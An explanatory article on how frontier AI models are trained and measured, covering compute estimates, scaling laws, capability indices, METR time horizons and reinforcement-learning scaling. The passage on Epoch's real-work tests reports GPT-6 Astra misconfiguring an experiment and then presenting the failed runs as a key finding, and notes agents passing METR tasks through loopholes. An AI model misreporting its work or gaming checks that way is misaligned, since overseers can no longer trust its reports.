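# The shift of frontier AI training towards reasoning, multimodal and agentic models, and the computing power it takes

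## What goes into training a large AI model, and how is it measured?

A large AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in the model until it does well on examples. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. In 2020 they predicted text, and by 2026 they could reason at length before answering, handle images and sound, and carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The amount of calculation, or compute, used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research group Epoch AI keeps up to date.

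### From raw text to a working model

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Developers can similarly cut images into patches.

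A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. The model converts tokens into lists of numbers, and each layer multiplies these lists by large tables of parameters. Each layer also has a step called attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The top of the stack gives every token in the vocabulary an estimated probability of coming next.

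In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in a passage. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 22% would have a loss of about 1.5, and a better model would have a lower loss.

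The Chinese company Moonshot AI described one such run in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). It pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and factual material, in batches of 67 million tokens, which works out at roughly 230,000 rounds of adjustment. Nearly all of the training used passages of 4,096 tokens. The company introduced longer passages only near the end, to extend the context length (the number of tokens the model can take into account at once) towards its final 128,000.

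A pretrained model can continue a text, but it has not been specifically trained to follow instructions or complete tasks. Post-training includes all later changes to the model's parameters. Moonshot began Kimi K2's post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which again trains the model to predict the next token, but on selected examples of good answers and successful tool use. It then used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a check scores each attempt, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to favour attempts that scored well. For programming tasks, the check can be a set of tests that the code must pass. Creative writing has no such test, so Moonshot had the model compare pairs of its own answers. RL is also the main way developers train models to reason, and its results follow their own scaling curves.

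After training, the parameters stay fixed, and people use the model. Running it is called inference. The model produces a token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text to produce the next token.

### Counting the operations

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a transformer a short rule gives a good estimate of the total:

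C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 counts the operations that training performs per parameter for each token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives it in matrix form. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies the parameter by an input from the layer below and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass works out the corrections by calculating how the loss would respond to a small change in the parameter and to a small change in that input. The lower layers need the second quantity to compute their own corrections. Calculating each quantity takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of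 six.

Inference has only the forward pass and so costs about 2 × N per token, a third as much.

The rule leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. For a conventional transformer, How To Scale Your Model estimates this computation at T/(8W) of the rest, where T is the passage length in tokens and W is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. With a width of 8,000 and passages of 4,096 tokens, the omitted computation adds about 6%. At 64,000 tokens, it takes as much computation as everything else together, so the rule suits ordinary pretraining much better than training on very long texts.

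The word "active" in the definition of N matters because of a design called mixture of experts. In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, the developer replaces one large block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters in total. In each of its expert layers, a token passes through eight of 384 experts, plus one that all tokens share, so only about 32 billion parameters are used for each token. The others still take up memory but don't add to the operation count.

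Developers accept the extra memory and complexity because the design saves compute. In Moonshot's small-scale experiments, adding experts while holding the active parameters constant kept lowering the loss. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with eight times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times as much compute as a model with 48 times as many. Moonshot has since gone further with Kimi K3, from July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of 896 experts per token, with 104 billion parameters active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). By the rule, each training token takes a little over three times as much compute as it did for K2.

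### A worked example

Kimi K2 makes a convenient example because Moonshot published both of the numbers that the rule needs:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The report's more exact count of 32.6 billion active parameters changes the answer by 2%.

Converting this into chip time requires the speed of a chip. NVIDIA lists its H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, the format Moonshot used. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips parameters that are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity and runs at half the speed, about 989 trillion. Chips in a large cluster also don't run at their peak all the time, because they spend some of it waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind the group's database of models, gives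 30–50% of peak as typical for large training runs. At 40%, an H100 performs about 396 trillion useful operations per second.

Dividing 3 × 10^24 by that speed gives 7.5 billion seconds, or roughly 2 million hours on one chip. Ten thousand chips would need just under nine days. These figures are a conversion, not a record of the actual training run. Moonshot used the H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market, and the calculation covers only pretraining.

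When a developer keeps its model's size secret but some details of its chips are known, training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and an assumed utilisation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method needs that extra assumption. It gives every entry an error range. Where a developer has reported the details, the range is a factor of three either way. For GPT-4, where Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports, the range is a factor of 31 either way, the widest it uses. Many published figures for frontier models are estimates of this kind, so small differences between them mean little.

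Clusters now contain many kinds of chip, so a common unit of capacity is useful. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, excluding any speed-up from sparsity, by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and networking, which also affect the speed of a real training run, but it works well enough as a guide to scale. The largest known data centre in November 2026 had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in theory enough to repeat Kimi K2's pretraining in an hour and a half.

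### What more compute buys

Developers spend on this scale because the loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow. A formula that describes this pattern is called a scaling law. The two best known, from 2020 and 2022, imply different ways to spend the money.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, if the developer split the compute well between model size and data. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should put most of the increase into size, making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely took this approach. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

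Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model with unlimited data would have, because no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by limited data, and it shrinks as D grows. A, B, α and β are constants estimated in the fit.

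With the fitted values (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), Gopher's size penalty is only 0.05 but its data penalty is 0.22, which means it was trained on too little data for its size. A model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times the data, uses about the same compute and has penalties of 0.09 and 0.14, so its predicted loss drops from 1.97 to 1.92. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. They concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

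It is still a little unclear why the first estimate was off. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the adjustments shrinks during training. Kaplan's team had not matched it to the length of each run. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They had left out the ones that convert tokens into numbers, which are a large share of the total in very small models. In the paper's experiments, changing only the counting method reproduced both results, while changing the schedules did not. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data behind the 2022 fit and got different constants, although *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice held up.

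Both laws are now mainly of historical interest. The 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train smaller models far past that ratio because smaller models are cheaper to run. Kimi K2 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter, though the comparison is loose because the 20-to-1 ratio comes from dense models.

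The general shape of the laws has held up better than the ratio, but it is easy to misread on a chart. Scaling charts nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP is as wide as the step from 10^24 to 10^25. Suppose a model's test score rises by five points per step. Each five points then takes ten times as much computing as the five before, even though the line is straight and looks like steady progress. A run the size of Kimi K2's would take the same 10,000 chips nine days. Scoring five points higher would take them about three months, and scoring ten points higher would take almost two and a half years.

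Kaplan's charts have a logarithmic vertical axis too, so a straight line on them means that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, here about 11%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that this is slow, since halving the loss took about a million times more compute. The essay calls this "poor but predictable scaling". It also grants that loss is a technical measure, and that the money a model earns may rise much faster than its loss falls.

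## What shows that models have moved from text to reasoning, seeing and acting?

Loss is a poor guide to what people can do with a model. The change since 2020 is easier to see in what developers released and in tests that score old and new models on the same scale.

### From GPT-3 to the agents of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and it took in and produced only text. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and also accepted images, although most users could not use images until that autumn. In May 2024, GPT-4o added speech as both input and output.

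The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train them to write out intermediate steps before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, along with a paper on how it was trained.

Agents for ordinary users arrived at about the same time. In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, which used screenshots to operate a web browser. A month later, Anthropic launched Claude Code, which edits and runs code in a programmer's own files. By September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days apart (Le Recul, *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, 2026), agents could do much longer jobs. OpenAI advertises Astra for filling out online forms, updating customer records, and installing software and fixing problems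 that appear on the screen. These tasks require a model to see, reason and act. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

As of December 2026, the leading public models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 family. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thought it not noticeably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday requests.

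### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, show how fast models are improving, which a list of releases can't. But each benchmark is useful only for a while, because once the best models score near 100% it can't tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (Epoch AI lists 41) into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a method similar to item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. The comparison works as long as enough models have taken more than one of the same tests.

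Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. A computer estimates C, D and α together from a table of models and their scores. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores close to 0% or 100% carry little information.

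The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any speed-up in the index has to come from the scores.

Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview and o1-mini appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The same ECI gain raises a model's score more on benchmarks with a steeper slope. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. By the ECI formula, a model that scores 20% on it would reach about 47% after gaining 6 points and 83% after gaining 14. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the same gains would take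 a model from 20% to about 29% or 43%.

A single overall score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a person, which has an everyday meaning that ECI points lack. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

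METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then gives an AI agent the same tasks, six times each, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for cases where the agent got a passing score through a loophole. Finally METR fits a curve of the same shape as the one behind the ECI:

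chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so they are closer to a freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the project.

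The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, a little over three working days, by November 2026. It found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase a year. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

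The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of tasks. METR's previous set had too few long tasks to give reliable results above 16 hours. The change in tasks makes the two endpoints hard to compare directly. Taken alone, they would give a doubling time of just over four months, which is still much faster than the old trend.

In checks by other analysts, METR's trend has held up better than its individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. ErnestScribbler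 could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the recent trend more impressive, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025 and their later gains were in the harder range.

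### Tests on real work

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, but a lot of paid work has neither. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the output by hand against the standard the organisation expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they are roughly level on the ECI.

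These percentages are shares of a checklist. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round in October, explained that a model scoring 65% hasn't necessarily done 65% of the work, because it may have met the easier requirements. Someone at Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a colleague had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better work by people.

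The result of zero tasks is partly due to how the tasks were selected. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. The best average score rose from 65% in October, shared by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to 82% three weeks later. In November two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is still short of the employee standard.

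Agents' scores on freelance work are also low but rising quickly. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and has people compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though some of the rise may come from better software around the model, which the Center changed at the same time.

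METR has found the same gap. In its November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

There is disagreement about how far the time horizons overstate performance at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes extrapolating METR's chart to real jobs, which METR also warns against. METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders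 of magnitude between kinds of valuable tasks.

### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

AI progress seems to have sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and a score built from WeirdML results. For each, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted later results. A single straight line would mean steady progress. On the first three measures, the best predictions overall came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

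Training compute probably doesn't explain the break, because Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But within a few months of the shift to reasoning in late 2024, developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning in post-training and to spend more compute on each answer. These changes came too close together for a chart of scores against release dates to separate their effects. For any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted the data well, so the break may be less sharp than a fit of two straight lines suggests.

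Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. Models on this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly where developers aimed their training. But the evidence is thin, because the results include only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

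The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where a program can check the answer. This makes the tasks easy to use in both benchmarks and reinforcement learning. The benchmarks therefore test the kind of work that the new training improves most directly, and the gain elsewhere could be much smaller. To find out how much each change contributed, a developer has to start from one pretrained model and vary the later training while holding the rest fixed.

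## How is a model trained to reason, and what does more computing power buy?

Several research teams have run experiments of this kind on reinforcement learning (RL), the main method for training models to reason. Most used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check.

### One step of training

A step starts with a batch of problems. The model makes several complete attempts at each one, called rollouts, which contain its intermediate reasoning and final answer. Rollouts on the same problem differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) normally used 48 problems per step, with 16 rollouts each. A rollout could use about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and 2,000 for the solution, and the model had to answer at once if it ran out of reasoning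 tokens.

Next, a program scores every rollout. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The program does not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a careful derivation.

A right answer to an easy problem is no sign of progress, so the raw score needs a point of comparison. Older methods train a second model to estimate what score to expect. A widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) saves that expense by comparing each rollout with the others on the same problem:

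advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The rarer result, right or wrong, always gets the larger adjustment. Suppose the model makes four attempts and one is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. With three right answers out of four, each right one would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.

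Finally, the training procedure changes the parameters. Pretraining makes every token of the text more likely. GRPO multiplies each adjustment by the rollout's advantage, so tokens from right answers become more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, including those of a mistaken step that the model later corrected. Useful steps become more likely relative to mistaken ones only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in right answers.

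If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group and the compute is wasted. Khatri and colleagues dropped such groups from each batch and permanently retired any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the pass rate that the model eventually reached. Another remedy is to score the intermediate steps. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a small model earned rewards for taking further steps while it had too little evidence, and lost them for guessing, even when the guess was right, so it could still learn from a group with no successes.

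### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, who did most of the work at Meta, studied whether the results of a long RL run can be predicted from a short one. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip, here NVIDIA's GB200, running for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the model's pass rate on them, the share of its answers that were right, every 100 steps.

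The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. As an illustration, take a model that starts at 0.25 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with B equal to 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours:

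| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.61 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours adds 15 percentage points. The next tenfold increase costs 900,000 hours and adds three.

Khatri and colleagues also tried fitting a power law, as pretraining researchers normally do, but it did badly on their longest run. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours lowered the implied ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the real curve levelled off near 0.65. The two formulas become the same at very high compute, so the sigmoid's advantage is that it also fits the early part of the run, which is the data a developer has when deciding whether to continue.

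That longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first half, and the second half stayed close to it. This result is useful for planning expensive runs, but it is a fairly easy test because it covers only a doubling of compute on a curve that was already flattening. In a second run, on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000, nearly three times the compute.

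The ceiling depended on the recipe, the set of choices about how to score, weight and process the rollouts. The team's own recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the recipes it tested from DeepSeek and the Chinese company MiniMax. Some methods did well early on but ended up lower. Training with small batches, for example, fell behind training with large ones after a faster start. A developer who compares two recipes in short training runs can therefore pick the wrong one, unless they compare fitted curves instead of the latest scores.

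One of the largest improvements came from calculating the model's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of the same run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Precision matters here because the chips that generate rollouts run different software from the chips that adjust the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training procedure divides one probability by the other, because the model has usually changed since it produced the rollout, and small errors in either number distort the adjustment.

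But the precision fix made little difference once the 8-billion-parameter model had the rest of the ScaleRL recipe, though it still helped on Llama 4 Scout. The same was true of most of the recipe's other components. The team reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, spending 16,000 GPU-hours on each test, or just over eight days on 80 chips. These changes mainly slowed learning and hardly moved the ceiling. Several of the components probably prevent the same instabilities, so their separate gains can't be added up.

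The ceiling also depends on the model and the set of problems. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Increasing the rollout limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. So when a run's performance levels off, a developer can still make progress by changing something other than the run's length.

### How far ahead the curves can predict

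Researchers have since tested these curves on other models and tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a line that is straight on a logarithmic scale and never levels off. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a second run added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

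Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened and the sigmoid predicted it better. Both formulas were reliable on mathematics tests but much less reliable on programming and planning tests. Khatri and colleagues had mostly tested their models on problems from the same collection they trained on, where performance is easier to predict.

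A straight line on a developer's chart is weak evidence that RL has no ceiling, because a sigmoid also looks straight in its middle stretch, before it bends towards its ceiling. Meta reported such a line in April 2026 for its model Muse Spark, whose training scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a straight line and did not try to estimate a ceiling, because most of its runs were too short to reach the bend.

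Predictions over a much longer range have worked in video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small game-playing networks without pretraining. Their predictions held for runs with up to 100 times the compute of those used for the fit. Average game scores didn't extrapolate well, because the points a game awards don't rise evenly with skill. The team therefore had pairs of agents play the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In one of the games, Craftax, ten times the compute added about 224 rating points. On the usual Elo scale, that means the agent trained with more compute would win nearly four times out of five.

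Even in Craftax, the best model size didn't rise steadily with compute. It grew over the range as a whole but fell over part of it. Zheng and colleagues argue from this that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary RL tasks. For language models, nobody has published a test over close to a hundredfold range, and pass rates on mathematics problems may be as hard to extrapolate as game scores.

### More problems or more attempts

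A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to divide it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the budget in rollouts:

C = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps

With a budget of a million rollouts and 32 problems per step, for example, a developer could adjust the model about 3,900 times with 8 attempts at each problem, but only about 240 times with 128. The team used about 120,000 hours of NVIDIA H200 chip time to compare such choices on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

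The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. On an easy set, where the main test model began with a 30–60% chance of solving each problem, 512 rollouts per problem worked best at the largest budgets, and using up to 2,048 brought no further gain. Runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and then stopped improving. The number of problems per step mattered much less, with changes to it shifting the pass rate on the easy set by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of rollouts per problem.

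Extra rollouts helped in different ways depending on how hard the problems were. On the easy set, they mainly made the model more reliable, so that it solved the same problem on all four tries. On a hard set, where the model started with at most a 6% chance of solving each problem, they mainly helped it solve problems it had never solved before. Much of this is because a larger group of rollouts is more likely to include at least one success. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, at least one rollout succeeds in 15% of groups of eight and 73% of groups of 64.

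The best group size was smaller on the hard set, because very large groups used much of the budget on problems that the model still couldn't solve. The team got better average results by adjusting the model more often on problems it had begun to solve.

Another drawback of training on many problems at once is that an adjustment that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. Some problems from the easy set ended up with a pass rate near zero. Larger groups reduced this interference but couldn't make up for a lack of problems. With only 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best group size peaked at 256, and at 512 the model overfitted, doing worse on new problems as training went on. Using more compute for RL therefore also requires more problems.

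Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered when the total batch stayed the same, but they compared only 8 to 32 rollouts. The *IsoCompute Playbook* covers a far wider range. The exact numbers in the *Playbook* varied with the model and the problems, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement on its own model and problems.

### How much can a model learn from one score?

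Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that RL makes very poor use of compute. He bases this on a count of bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after every prediction. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits of new information per token for most of pretraining. In RL with right-or-wrong scores, the model gets at most one bit from a whole rollout. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that an agent may write a million tokens on a task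 that takes a person an hour and a half, which would make the difference more than a millionfold. Overall, he estimates a difference of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

A score carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08, because the result is rarely a surprise. This is another reason to remove problems that are too easy or too hard.

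Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. He adds that partial credit could provide more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment is not.

Experiments support this estimate of how little information RL supplies. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested it by freezing a model and training only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. If the estimate is right, a tiny adapter should have room for all the information. The company trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which provides at most 320,000 bits, or one per rollout. The smallest adapter of the standard type, with 3 million parameters (less than 0.04% of the model), did as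 well as training the whole model. In supervised training on large datasets, small adapters lacked the capacity and did worse than training the whole model. By the same count, the 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raising Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on a set of school-level word problems by training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. Supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would help explain the result, and Llama models needed more parameters for the same gain. On six harder mathematics tests, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

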